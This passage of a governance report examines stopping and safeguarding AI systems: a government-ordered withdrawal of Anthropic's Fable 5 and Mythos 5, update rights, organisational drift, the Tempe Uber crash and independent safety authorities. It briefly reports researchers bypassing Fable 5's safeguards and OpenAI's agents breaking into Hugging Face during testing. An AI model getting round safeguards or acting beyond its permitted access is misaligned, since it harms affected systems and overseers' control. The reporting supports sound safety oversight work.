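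The Act also requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and the companies that supply its components. It does not require one between the provider and the deployer, and it does not give the deployer a right to refuse an update or return to an earlier version. European hospitals will still have to negotiate these rights when the high-risk rules take effect.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

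A government can also stop a system against the wishes of both the supplier and its customers. On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a US export-control directive suspending all foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5. The directive came from the Commerce Department, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and that the company could not reliably verify users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Anthropic had 90 minutes to do this, according to an Axios headline cited in *The Law of Stop*.

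The government had learned of a report describing how Amazon researchers bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic complied with the order but argued that less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities.

Some US organisations regained access to Mythos 5 after the government approved this on 26 June. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own services on 1 July, with access through the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds to follow. A new classifier blocked the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases, but it also flagged more harmless coding requests and sent them to an older model. McCann (2026), in *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos*, warned businesses not to expect a simple return to normal after the 19-day suspension. Any customer who had tested Fable 5 before 12 June would have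 needed to test it again.

Fable 5 had been public for only three days, so few hospitals or plants can have depended on it. If the hospital's deterioration alert had run on such a model for a year, the hospital would have needed seven or eight extra nurses for a twelve-hour shift that Friday night, because manual checks on its twelve wards take 180 hours of nursing time a day. Over 19 days, those checks would have cost about $250,000.

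No contract could have kept the model running, because the supplier had to obey the order. The hospital would have needed to warn every ward immediately, because a nurse who sees no alert can't tell whether the system has stopped working or has nothing to report. It would also have needed a tested fallback and a list of everything that relied on the model, including other companies' products built on it.

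A second model that the hospital had already tested would have helped too. Anthropic's other models stayed available, so a customer could have switched to one of them that evening. A future order might cover all of a supplier's models, so a chemical plant with more at stake might prefer a substitute from another company. Each substitute needs its own local test and threshold, and both must be redone after every update, so keeping one is worthwhile mainly where manual work is expensive or unsafe. An organisation could instead run a model on its own computers, where the supplier cannot withdraw it remotely, but it would then have to find and repair faults itself.

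Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need access controls based on users' nationality. Such controls might let some staff keep access under a similar order, but a hospital with many foreign nurses would still lose much of the alert's protection.

When the FAA grounded the Boeing 737 MAX, it let aircraft already in the air land. The June directive made no similar allowance for customers in the middle of critical work. A future order could give registered hospitals and plants 24 hours to switch to their fallback. The government might object that attackers could use the same 24 hours, so only customers whose identity the supplier had already checked should get the extra time. The problem may recur because, according to *The Law of Stop*, the June stop rested on export-control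 powers and US law still has no dedicated process for ordering an AI system to stop. Bove (2026) calls the settlement a "fragile truce" in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

### One customer's veto and everyone's safety fix

Anthropic fixed the reported bypass for all its users with one new classifier. If 100 hospitals shared a model and each could veto changes to it, the supplier might be unable to release such a fix. Even if each hospital independently objected to only one update in twenty, at least one hospital would object to about 99 per cent of updates (1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰). A hospital's right to delay updates should therefore apply only to the version it uses.

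This still burdens the supplier. If it releases updates monthly and hospitals can delay them by 90 days, it might have to maintain four versions at once, including old ones with known faults. If an intruder could use a weakness in an old version to reach shared systems, one hospital's delay could also put the others at risk.

A hospital that waits to test an update may harm its own patients as well. Suppose one update in ten lowers detection at the hospital by 15 points, and the hospital misses seven or eight additional patients before it notices. Installing an update untested then leads to an average of about 0.75 additional missed patients. With 40 cases a month, delaying a repair that restores detection from 65 to 80 per cent leads to 6 additional missed patients a month, so the hospital should install it immediately and test it afterwards. If an update raises detection by only one point,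 a month's delay leads to 0.4 additional missed patients, and it is better to test first. For a month's delay, the two harms are equal when the improvement is just under two points. A hospital that can complete its test within days would miss fewer patients while waiting.

Contracts could therefore require suppliers to install urgent repairs immediately and explain them to the hospital the same day, while letting the hospital delay routine updates for up to 60 days. Because suppliers would be tempted to call too many updates urgent, the hospital should count the updates labelled urgent and ask for a written reason for each.

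Anthropic's draft severity scale for bypasses of its safeguards could serve as a partial model. It rates each bypass by how much capability it adds, how many kinds of task it works for, how easily someone could turn it into an attack and how easily others could find it. The company proposes to begin deploying preliminary measures as soon as it confirms one of the most severe bypasses. A scale for the deterioration alert would have to measure harm to patients instead, such as how many more patients the alert misses because of the fault.

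The supplier may reasonably refuse to restore an old version with a dangerous security flaw. If the new version is also unsafe for the hospital's patients, suspension is the only option, so the hospital should insist on the right to suspend without penalty even if it has to give up other rights. A small hospital may lack the bargaining power to get that right on its own and may have to negotiate jointly with other buyers. If joint negotiation also fails, the medical director should include the supplier's charge for suspension in the cost of stopping before she approves the alert, because she may have to pay it when a patient is at risk.

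## How safeguards are bypassed under commercial pressure

A supplier's charge for suspending an alert gives the medical director a reason to leave a doubtful one running, and similar costs give people reasons to weaken the measures that protect patients. A safeguard is a technical or staffing measure that prevents or limits harm from a system, such as the nurses' own rounds or the rule that the alert must detect 80 per cent of deteriorating patients. To bypass a safeguard is to disable, weaken or work around it. A physician who rejects a system's recommendation is overriding an output, and safeguards often exist to allow this. Commercial pressure is the influence of revenue, cost, schedule or competition on a decision that affects safety, whether or not anyone mentions money.

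### Drift towards the limit of safe operation

In *Risk management in a dynamic society*, Jens Rasmussen (1997) explains how an organisation can become unsafe without anyone choosing it. He describes daily work as movement within a space that has three limits. Past the first, the organisation goes out of business; past the second, its staff have more work than they will accept; and past the third, the work is no longer safe.

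Within those limits people can do a job in many ways, and they constantly try small variations, which Rasmussen compares to the random movements of gas molecules. But managers favour the cheaper variations, and workers discover which ones take less effort. Both pressures push the work towards the limit of safety. If a night nurse skips the 4 am round once and nothing happens, she learns that skipping it saves 40 minutes. A year later the ward may have stopped doing that round without anyone having proposed it.

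The safety limit is also the hardest of the three to see. Overspending appears in the monthly accounts, and an overworked nurse knows she is tired. But hazardous organisations have several defences, so losing one usually has no visible effect. Suppose 480 patients a year deteriorate, and the alert, the nurses' rounds and a doctor's evening review each independently miss one in ten. All three will then miss the same patient about once every two years. If the hospital drops the evening review, about five patients a year will get past the other two checks. If it then drops the rounds as well, the alert alone will miss 48. The manager who cut the rounds may have thought two other checks remained, because another department ran the evening review. In practice, the checks would tend to miss the same difficult patients, so the hospital would start with less protection than this calculation suggests.

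Rasmussen's main example is the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which capsized off Zeebrugge in Belgium in 1987. His diagram of the causes includes equipment that added weight, lorries with excess loads, too many passengers, time pressure from operations managers and the ship's transfer to a port with a different berth. People in separate departments and companies made these decisions at different times, each trying to save money or time in their own work. None of them could see how much of the safety margin the others had used up. An ordinary slip could then set off the accident. Rasmussen argues that if an extra safety measure had prevented that slip, another slip would probably have caused an accident later.

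He considers three remedies. Widening the margin between normal work and the limit may achieve little, because people adapt by using up the extra margin. Safety campaigns counter the pressure to save money and effort, but only while they continue. He considers the most promising remedy to be showing people where the limit is and letting them practise working near it. For the hospital, this could mean displaying on each ward which checks are running that night, so that a manager who wants to drop one can see which would remain.

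Rasmussen also cites court reports on Bhopal, Flixborough and Chernobyl as evidence of the same drift. All three cases ended in disaster, so they cannot show how many organisations drift and then correct themselves. His theory plausibly explains how safety declines, but it does not predict when a particular hospital will cross the limit.

### When skipping a safety test pays

Some people know exactly which step they are leaving out, unlike Rasmussen's workers, who mostly don't realise how close they are to the limit. *Shortcuts in Complex Engineering Systems* (Garber and Paté-Cornell, 2012) models a principal who commissions a project and an agent who can cut corners to finish it on time. In the model, illicit shortcuts depend closely on the agent's incentives and on how much effort he makes from the beginning to stay on schedule. The principal can discourage shortcuts through the payments,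 penalties and inspections she chooses.

A simpler example with invented numbers shows how these parts interact. A project manager has to install a new version of the alert by a fixed date, and he must test it on the hospital's own patients first. If he is behind schedule when the test is due, doing it will make him late and cost him $100,000. If he skips it, he will finish on time, but there is a 25 per cent chance that an inspector will find out and fine him $200,000. He skips the test when

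chance of inspection × fine < penalty for lateness.

The left side is $50,000, so he skips it. Spending $30,000 on extra work at the beginning would have reduced his chance of falling behind from 80 to 40 per cent. But falling behind costs him only $50,000 on average, so the extra work would save him only $20,000. Because the shortcut is easy, he also has no reason to start early.

| Change to the original terms | Does he do the extra work early? | Chance he skips the test | Chance the project is late |
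|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 80% | 0% |
| Inspectors catch 60% of skipped tests | Yes | 0% | 40% |
| The fine rises to $500,000 | Yes | 0% | 40% |
| The fine rises to $500,000, but he can pay only $250,000 | No | 80% | 0% |
| The lateness penalty falls to $40,000 | No | 0% | 80% |
| The early work costs him only $10,000 | Yes | 40% | 0% |

Under the original terms, the project is never late, so an executive who sees only delivery dates will think this manager is excellent. More inspection makes him do the test and start earlier. A large fine has the same effect, but only if he can pay it, which is why limited liability matters in Garber and Paté-Cornell's analysis. Reducing the lateness penalty makes him less likely to skip the test but increases delay. Paying for extra staff at the beginning halves the number of skipped tests, even without inspection.

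The example assumes that the manager cares only about money. If he would give up more than $50,000 to avoid exposing patients to an untested alert, he would run the test under the original terms. The example also assumes that the inspector is willing to report him. If the executive who employs the inspector wants the alert installed on time, the chance of a fine may be close to zero, whatever the contract specifies.

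### Five kinds of bypass

Skipping the test clearly breaks a rule. Other bypasses are harder to recognise because someone gave permission or because the safeguard still seems to work. The table uses the deterioration alert as its example, which is itself a safeguard against nurses missing a patient who is getting worse.

| What happens | Example | Why it can seem reasonable | What a later reviewer sees |
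|---|---|---|---|
| Someone switches off a safeguard that trips too often | A ward mutes the alert | Most of the alarms are false | A gap in the log |
| Someone raises its threshold | The IT department raises the score from 40 to 50 | Nurses have complained | Fewer false alarms |
| Managers remove the human back-up | The hospital ends the night rounds | The alert covers the same patients | Lower staffing costs |
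| A temporary exception becomes permanent | A mute meant for one weekend lasts a year | Nobody has asked about it since | A permission with an old date |
| The organisation rewrites the rule | A committee lowers the minimum detection rate from 80 to 60 per cent | The old target was "unrealistic" | Full compliance |

Muting the alert is the easiest bypass to discover, because the software stops recording alarms. Raising the threshold leaves the alert running and, as Holmstrom and Milgrom's multitask model would predict, improves the hospital's measured results while leaving patients outside those measures worse off.

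Removing the human back-up also makes the other bypasses harder to discover. Nurses who still do their rounds will find some of the patients whom a muted alert missed and may ask why it was silent. Without the rounds, the hospital may not learn of these patients until they collapse. According to Kasneci and Kasneci, hidden AI failures in general weaken the human and institutional checks that would have caught them.

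Temporary exceptions accumulate because, once approved, they continue without any further decision. If a hospital grants 20 a month and staff forget to close one in ten, it will have 48 forgotten exceptions after two years, though each may have been sensible when it was approved.

A hospital can get an alert that would otherwise fail through inspection by lowering the standard. Inspectors compare practice with the current rule, so once the minimum detection rate is lowered to 60 per cent, an alert that detects 65 per cent passes. The change may be justified, for instance if no product could meet the old target. But the people who want to keep the alert running should not be the only ones who decide this, and the hospital should keep the old minimum in its reports so that the reduction remains visible.

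### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had installed its own driving system in the car, a Volvo XC90, and had one employee at the wheel to take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash from the car's data. The next table is based on the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

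| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg, and the software classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | The classification switches between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 | The software classifies her as a bicycle but does not expect her to enter the car's path |
| 1.5 | It classifies her as an unknown object partly in the car's lane and plans to steer round her |
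| 1.2 | It recognises that a collision is imminent and begins a one-second wait |
| 0.2 | The wait ends, and the system sounds an alarm and plans to slow down gradually |
| 0.02 | The operator begins to steer |

Uber's car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph. It had detected her in good time but never predicted her path correctly, because the software discarded its record of her movements whenever it reclassified her. The software also did not consider that a pedestrian away from a crosswalk might be crossing the road. Uber's human operators routinely encountered people crossing this way, and the company trained them to expect it.

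Several safeguards might still have prevented Herzberg's death. The Volvo had its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, but both switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Uber and Volvo told investigators that the two systems were incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to choose between conflicting commands. When Volvo simulated the crash with its own system switched on, the car avoided Herzberg in 17 of 20 variations and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, and the NTSB concluded only that Volvo's system might have prevented the crash or made it less severe.

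Uber added the one-second delay to deal with false alarms. When a situation called for very hard braking, the software held back while it checked the hazard or the operator took over, without alerting her to the delay. If its maximum permitted braking could not prevent the collision after that second, it did not brake hard to reduce the force of the impact. The delay alone probably did not decide the outcome, because the design also limited how quickly braking could build up. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that braking within those limits from the start of the emergency would have reduced the impact speed to about 30 mph.

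Both design choices relied on an attentive operator. Until autumn 2017, Uber put two people in each car, one to watch the road and one to record what the system did. It then gave both jobs to one person. Fortune (2019) reported that other companies, such as Cruise, used two. The lone operator in Tempe was streaming a television programme on her phone and looked down for about a third of the time the car was moving. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash.

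A camera in the car recorded the operator, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings. Between April 2017 and February 2018, they caught 18 operators breaking the rule against using phones, and Uber dismissed nine and retrained nine. Supervisors usually checked recordings after someone reported a possible violation, and nobody had reported this operator. She had completed the route 73 times in automated mode and had received an award for her performance in the last quarter of 2017. Uber's testing group had no safety division or dedicated safety manager, so its head of operations also managed safety, despite lacking experience in it.

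The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber's inadequate risk assessment, its poor supervision of operators and its lack of measures against complacency, and attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture. Other contributing factors were Herzberg's crossing away from a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and Arizona's weak oversight of testing. The NTSB found that two design decisions, switching off the Volvo system and limiting braking, had increased the risk of testing on public roads.

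Uber said it removed the second operator partly so that it could run more test cars, in principle twice as many with the same staff. This is the clearest sign of commercial pressure, although the NTSB's probable cause and findings do not mention a deadline, a budget or a competitor. Uber's other reason was that a new tablet had made recording events easier. The NTSB agreed that the task had become simpler but found that the one remaining operator had more to do than before and had to look away from the road to use the tablet.

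For the other bypasses, the evidence of commercial pressure is indirect. After the crash, Uber changed the frequency of its own radars and worked with Volvo on the conflict between braking commands. By December 2018 the factory safeguards could stay on while Uber's system drove, so the incompatibility could be solved with time and engineering. But the report does not show whether anyone at Uber had proposed these changes before the crash and been refused because of cost. The engineers might have accepted an easy solution and trusted the operator.

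The crash fits Rasmussen's account well in one respect. The NTSB points out that the effect of removing one safeguard depends on how good the remaining ones are. Uber had removed the second operator, who could have watched the road, and disabled the Volvo's automatic braking, so each change mattered more than it would have alone.

### A company rewrites its own pause rule

An organisation can also remove a safeguard openly by changing its policy. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it manages the risks of more capable models. The new version dropped a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

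AI developers have a serious argument for making a pause conditional on what their rivals do. If a careful company stops while less careful rivals continue, the dangerous technology may arrive just as soon, and the careful company will have less influence over it. A developer that pauses alone may protect nobody from a competitor's model, whereas a hospital that suspends a faulty alert can protect its own patients whatever other hospitals do.

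The objection is that the new condition excuses the company from pausing when competition is close, which is when the pledge was most useful. A rival's progress does not change how dangerous Anthropic's own model is. Every company could also use the same reasoning, and all of them would continue because none had a big enough lead. A pause that applied to every developer would answer both sides, but no single company can impose one.

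Unlike the project manager's skipped test, Anthropic's change was public, so outsiders could compare the new rule with the old one. Anthropic also still exercised some voluntary restraint, freezing some of its training environments two months later. But after the change, continuing without adequate safeguards might comply with the policy, in which case an auditor who checked only for compliance would find nothing wrong.

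### Controlled bypasses in process plants

Sometimes an organisation has to bypass a safeguard. For example, engineers may need to disable the automatic trip that shuts down a chemical reactor at high pressure so that they can replace a faulty sensor while the reactor is running. A well-run plant treats this as a small, temporary change to its safety case. Someone with the necessary authority approves it in writing for a fixed period. Until the trip is working again, other measures replace some of the lost protection, such as a lower operating pressure or an operator assigned only to watch a second gauge. Staff record the bypass in a log that each new shift reads.

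Limiting how long a safeguard is bypassed removes much of the risk. Suppose dangerous pressure occurs on average once in ten years. If engineers disable the pressure trip for eight hours, the chance that they will need it in that time is about 1 in 11,000. If everyone forgets to switch it back on for a year, the chance is about 1 in 10.

A hospital could use the same procedure when the nurse in charge of a ward mutes an alert because of false alarms and switches to manual checks. The mute would end automatically after one shift, and the safety officer would have to sign any extension. The log would also include changes to thresholds and staffing, because raising the alert threshold from 40 to 50 can remove as much protection as muting the alert for part of the day.

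A person often replaces a disabled safeguard, but this is less reliable with AI because people become complacent when a system rarely fails. In Uber's Tempe crash, the operator was supposed to make up for the disabled factory braking and the software's delay. A plan that relies on a person's attention should therefore include a way to check it. After the crash, Uber installed cameras that alerted the operator and a supervisor when the operator looked away from the road for several seconds.

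Organisations also find it harder to know how much protection an AI safeguard provides. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that nuclear plants define safe ranges for variables such as pressure and temperature, and use separate protection systems to keep the plant within them. An engineer who disables one of these systems can say which limit it enforced. If the main system is a learned model whose behaviour nobody can predict in detail, Bloomfield and Rushby recommend compensating with another component, such as a guard that checks the system while it runs and whose own reliability the engineers have established. Disabling that guard is more serious than disabling one around a well-understood machine, so a more senior person should approve it. Retraining the model to behave better would not replace the guard, because the engineers would still be relying on the component they could not verify.

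A safeguard that trips too often is a purely commercial problem only if stopping is safe and people continue to take the safeguard seriously. A reactor that shuts down safely ten times a year for no good reason loses production but hurts nobody, and the same could be true of a chatbot filter that blocks harmless questions. A car that brakes hard for no reason, however, may cause the driver behind to hit it. Uber recorded 37 crashes and incidents involving its test cars in the 18 months before the Tempe crash, and in 25 of them another vehicle struck the test car from behind, although the NTSB does not say that unnecessary braking caused them. In a hospital, false alarms take nurses away from other patients, and nurses learn to ignore later alarms.

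Even harmless false trips are costly, which gives managers a reason to disable the safeguard. The safety function should therefore treat a high rate of false trips as an early warning of a bypass, and someone should be responsible for reducing that rate. Uber eventually phased out its one-second delay and tested at no more than 25 mph, and it reported no increase in false alarms at that speed. The company accepted slower testing, with slower cars on far fewer roads, instead of turning the safeguard off.

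### How common are such bypasses?

Most of the cases in this section became known through a disaster, so they cannot show whether organisations give up safety for profit as routinely as people who write about accidents often suggest. Suppose 1,000 plants each have a 1 per cent chance of a serious accident in a year, and 900 have disabled a safeguard that makes no difference to the risk. About ten plants will have an accident, and investigators will find a bypass at about nine of them. The bypasses will look like the cause, although they were just as common at the plants that had no accident.

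Rasmussen observes that workers almost never follow rules to the letter, even in nuclear power plants, and that their departures can be rational given their workload and time limits. Employees who want to disrupt a public service without going on strike can do so by following every rule. After an accident, an investigator can therefore nearly always find someone who broke a rule. To show that a bypass mattered, the investigator has to explain how it contributed to the accident, as the NTSB did by comparing the disabled Volvo system with the braking that Uber had put in its place.

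Some bypasses make an organisation safer. If a faulty sensor makes an alarm sound all night, a nurse who mutes it may hear a real alarm from the next bed. Leaving the Volvo's emergency braking on without resolving the conflict between the two systems could have created a new hazard. A count of disabled safeguards would include these cases along with the reckless ones.

Commercial pressure can be hard to distinguish from bad design. Michael Wright, director of health, safety and environment at the United Steelworkers union, says in Safety+Health's *Management responsibility* that managers often begin by blaming a worker for taking a shortcut. When his union investigates, it finds that "the shortcut was almost inevitable given the way the job was structured". He describes a plant worker who was seriously injured after stepping on a slow-moving conveyor belt to cross it. The plant might have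 left out a footbridge to save money, or its designers might never have considered how people would cross. The worker would have taken the same shortcut either way, but only the first explanation involves commercial pressure.

Managers who remove a safeguard because they do not understand the risk can also appear to be yielding to commercial pressure. The NTSB concluded that Uber had not adequately recognised the risk that operators would become complacent. If so, the managers who removed the second operator may have believed they were giving up very little safety for a lot more testing. Pressure to run more cars could still have made them less inclined to examine the risk, but that is a weaker claim than saying they knowingly accepted it.

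Commercial pressure is a more convincing explanation when there is evidence that someone warned about the danger before the decision, that a safer option existed but cost more or took longer, and that the people who rejected it gave output or cost as a reason. Uber's removal of the second operator meets the last condition, and a safer option existed, since Uber had been using two operators. The NTSB's findings do not establish that anyone had warned the managers.

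To estimate how common bypasses are, investigators would have to look at organisations that have not had an accident. A health system could pick 50 alerts at random and compare their thresholds, mutes and staffing with the original approvals. If ten had weaker protection than approved, the share among all the health system's alerts would probably lie between 11 and 33 per cent. The investigators would then find out who made each change, whether that person had the authority to make it, and whether it made patients less safe.

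Investigators could also compare how often nurses mute the alert in busy and quiet periods. If nurses mute it in 12 of every 1,000 shifts when the wards are full and in 4 of every 1,000 when they are not, workload is a plausible cause. But full wards also have more patients and therefore more false alarms, so the investigators should compare mutes per false alarm. If that rate is the same in both periods, the hospital needs a more accurate alert. If it is three times as high when the wards are full, more nurses would probably help.

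## Whether an independent safety authority works

Managers who remove a safeguard under pressure often have the authority to do so, because the person who is responsible for output also decides how much protection the work needs. An independent safety authority would separate these roles. The person who can refuse or stop a system would not report to the person who gains from running it, and would not earn more when it runs. The safety officer could withdraw the deterioration alert, for example, and the head of inpatient services could not reverse her decision, set her salary or write her appraisal.

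### What independence consists of

A safety officer can be independent in one respect and dependent in another, so the idea is easier to judge in parts.

| Component | What the safety officer needs | How she can lose it |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting line | A superior who does not answer for output | Her superior gives way to a chief executive who wants the system running |
| Budget | Money that the business owner cannot cut | The project pays for her tests, then stops paying |
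| Information | Direct access to logs, patient charts and staff | She sees only what the project team sends her |
| Technical competence | Enough skill to question the supplier's evidence | Her best analyst leaves for a better-paid job building such systems |
| Job protection | The same pay and post after a refusal as before it | A reorganisation abolishes her post |
| Power to decide | A refusal that takes effect at once | Managers treat her refusal as advice |

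Adobe has concentrated on whom its AI steering committee reports to. Each AI system has a named owner, and the central committee handles problems escalated to it. The committee reports to the trust and security organisation instead of the product team. Joseph Wallace, who runs the programme, explains in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East that people who can refuse approval should not report to those who benefit from it. He does not say who controls the committee's budget, whether its members' bonuses depend on sales or how often it has stopped a product. Reporting lines inside a company normally meet at the chief executive, so the arrangement separates the committee from the product teams but not from Adobe's need for revenue.

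### Evidence from banks

The best quantitative evidence comes from banking, where traders can earn bonuses for years on risks that eventually cause a huge loss. In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (2012, published in the *Journal of Finance* in 2013), Ellul and Yerramilli studied 72 US bank holding companies that held 78 per cent of the banking system's assets at the end of 2007. They used company filings to build an index of how strong and independent each bank's risk management was. Four of its six parts concern the chief risk officer: whether the bank had one, whether they were an executive officer, whether they were among the five best-paid executives, and how their pay compared with the chief executive's. The other two concern the board's risk committee, and record whether it had an independent member with experience in finance and whether it met more often than average.

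Their main measure, tail risk, is the average fall in a bank's share price on the worst 5 per cent of trading days in a year, or about 12 days. Tail risk averaged 4.7 per cent. When they compared each bank with itself over time, a rise of one standard deviation in the index was followed by a 13 per cent reduction in tail risk the next year, which would lower the average to about 4.1 per cent. When they compared different banks, tail risk was only 5 per cent lower for the same difference in the index. Banks with a high index in 2005 and 2006 also had fewer bad loans and higher profits during the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008.

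However, prudent banks may choose both a powerful risk officer and a safer business. The banks that did worst in the Russian financial crisis of 1998 had weaker risk functions over the following decade and did not strengthen them more than other banks did, which gives this explanation some support. Comparing the same bank over time removes the effect of permanent differences in culture, but a bank's attitude to risk can change. A new chief executive who wants less risk might appoint a strong risk officer and sell the most dangerous assets in the same year, and the officer would appear to have caused the improvement.

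Ellul and Yerramilli try to rule this out by predicting each bank's index from how much other banks of similar size had strengthened theirs between 1998 and 2000, which the bank itself did not choose. The link with lower tail risk remained. But the test is not conclusive, because banks of similar size also tend to have similar businesses and regulators. Ellul and Yerramilli accept that the two explanations are very difficult to separate.

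One of their more direct tests also gave a weak result. If strong risk officers had restrained the traders, banks with such officers should have held fewer of the mortgage securities at the centre of the crisis. They did, but the difference was no longer statistically significant after adjustment for the unusually large holdings of the biggest banks.

The study offers only indirect evidence for the proposal about reporting lines and pay. Its index measures the risk officer's rank and pay and the board's attention, but not whom the officer reported to or whether the officer's bonus depended on profits. The officer's actual pay was unavailable in about four-fifths of cases, so Ellul and Yerramilli used a substitute. All the banks had a chief risk officer by 2008, so appointing one was not enough to avoid the crisis. Within a given bank, neither the officer's relative pay nor the quality of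 board oversight was significantly linked to tail risk by itself. The components may work together, or 72 banks may have been too few to separate their effects.

The result may also not apply to physical safety. A bank that makes a disastrous bet loses its own money, which gives its directors a reason to support the risk officer, whereas most of the harm from a faulty alert falls on patients. A bank can often reduce a risk by selling part of what it holds, while a hospital that stops an alert needs nurses to do the alert's work. Ellul (2015), in *The Role of Risk Management in Corporate Governance*, also says the benefit depends on the risk function suiting the bank's business model and culture, so a hospital that copied only the organisation chart might gain little.

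### NASA after the Columbia accident

The space shuttle *Columbia* broke up while returning to Earth on 1 February 2003, killing seven astronauts. A piece of foam from the fuel tank had damaged its wing during launch. Foam had struck shuttles on earlier flights, and managers had come to see it as a maintenance problem. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) recommended an independent technical authority responsible for all technical requirements and all waivers of them. "The programme should not be deciding its own margins," said board member Stephen Turcotte, as reported by Graham Warwick of FlightGlobal.

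Under the board's list of minimum powers, published by Spaceflight Now, the authority would set technical standards, run the hazard-reporting systems, decide which events counted as anomalies and independently verify that a shuttle was ready to launch. Only the authority could grant a waiver. The power to define an anomaly may be as important as the power to stop a launch, because a safety officer has little reason to stop one if managers have already classified the warning signs as normal.

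The Columbia Accident Investigation Board also wanted NASA headquarters to fund the authority directly. The board reported that the human space flight programme had paid for NASA's reliability and quality office in the early 1960s, and that the office had disappeared from the organisation charts by 1963. Whether or not the funding arrangement contributed to its disappearance, the office had relied for funding on a programme whose work it was supposed to judge.

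NASA put the new authority in its Chief Engineer's office. The task group that reviewed preparations for the next flight concluded that NASA had met the intent of the recommendation, because shuttle managers no longer directly controlled the technical requirements (assessment carried by SpaceRef). NASA had also set up an Engineering and Safety Center to provide independent testing, analysis and review across the agency (NASA, 2004). Its engineers could supply expertise that an official with only the power to approve would lack.

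The shuttle then flew 22 more missions without losing a crew, which is weak evidence that the authority worked. NASA had lost two shuttles in its first 113 flights, and at that rate the chance of 22 safe flights in a row was about two in three. NASA also made technical changes, such as adding a boom with sensors to look for damage in orbit, so even a much longer safe record would not isolate the effect of the new authority.

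Later reviews suggest that independence needs constant upkeep. The NASA Office of Inspector General (2025) examined the agency's standing review boards, which are separate from the technical authority and assess projects at major milestones. It concluded that decentralising the process had left a gap in agency-level oversight and potentially created a conflict of interest by giving the mission directorates a role in reviews of their own projects.

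The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, which advises NASA and Congress, listed technical authority among the agency's biggest challenges in its 2025 report, according to NASA. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *NASA's 2025 safety report flags ISS aging systems, Artemis risk* says the panel wants that authority to be independent of cost and schedule pressure, with consistent standards across programmes, adequate resources and lasting support from leaders. SpaceQ's *NASA faces structural and budgetary challenges in low Earth orbit* reports that budget cuts will reduce NASA's staff to its smallest since 1960, and that contracts to buy services from private companies make it less clear who is accountable for safety. An official can therefore keep all her formal powers but lose the engineers who would have advised her when to use them.

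### Boeing employees who act for the regulator

Aviation also uses a much weaker form of separation. The FAA lets some employees of aircraft manufacturers approve parts of a design on its behalf. These employees know the aircraft far better than a visiting inspector could, and the FAA has too few engineers to check everything itself. But the manufacturer pays them, and their colleagues want the aircraft certified on time.

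An external regulator can also give way to the company it oversees. After two crashes led regulators to ground the Boeing 737 MAX, a US House of Representatives committee investigated how the FAA had certified the aircraft. The FAA had authorised some Boeing employees to do certification work on its behalf, which the committee's 2020 report described as an inherent conflict of interest. Some of these employees had felt undue pressure, and some had failed to pass on safety information to the FAA. The committee also heard of cases in which FAA managers had overruled their own technical experts at Boeing's request.

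A law Congress passed in December 2020 requires the FAA to approve the individuals a manufacturer selects, protects their contact with FAA specialists and prohibits managers from interfering with their work. In 2024, an expert panel requested by Congress reported that Boeing's changes to the reporting line had reduced the opportunities for interference. Retaliation was still possible, however, particularly through salaries and the ranking of employees for furlough.

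### Who decides at AI companies

Companies that develop advanced AI models supply them to other organisations and also run hazardous tests themselves, as OpenAI did when its agents broke into Hugging Face. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published safety policies of 12 AI companies against 65 criteria based on practice in aviation, nuclear power and other high-risk industries. Total scores ranged from 8 to 34 per cent. The table gives medians, calculated from the paper's scores, for the criteria most relevant to who decides.

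| What the policy provides | Median score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| A protocol for go/no-go decisions | 62.5% | 75%, at six companies |
| A procedure for escalating incidents | 25% | 75%, Nvidia |
| A named owner for each main risk | 10% | 75%, Microsoft |
| People who can challenge management | 10% | 50%, at three companies |
| External auditors | 10% | 90%, G42 |
| An executive risk officer | 0% | 75%, Anthropic |
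| A risk committee of managers | 0% | 90%, G42 |
| A board committee that oversees risk decisions | 0% | 90%, OpenAI and Naver |
| Internal audit of AI risks | 0% | 50%, Microsoft |

A company can score well for its go/no-go protocols by specifying who decides and on what basis, even if that person is the chief executive, so the relatively high scores do not show that the decisions are independent. OpenAI scored 75 per cent with a policy that lets its leaders make all final decisions, if necessary without its safety advisory group. A board committee can reverse those decisions. Anthropic's policy at the time gave the decision to the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer. Stelling and colleagues could not tell whether that officer's job was to make risk decisions or to challenge them.

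Outsiders may not learn which body is responsible. Google DeepMind's earlier policy named three internal councils, but the next version referred only to an "appropriate governance function". A reader of the policy can't tell whether the company kept the same councils or moved the decision to someone with less interest in safety. The assessment doesn't show which happened either, because it covers only what companies publish, not what they do.

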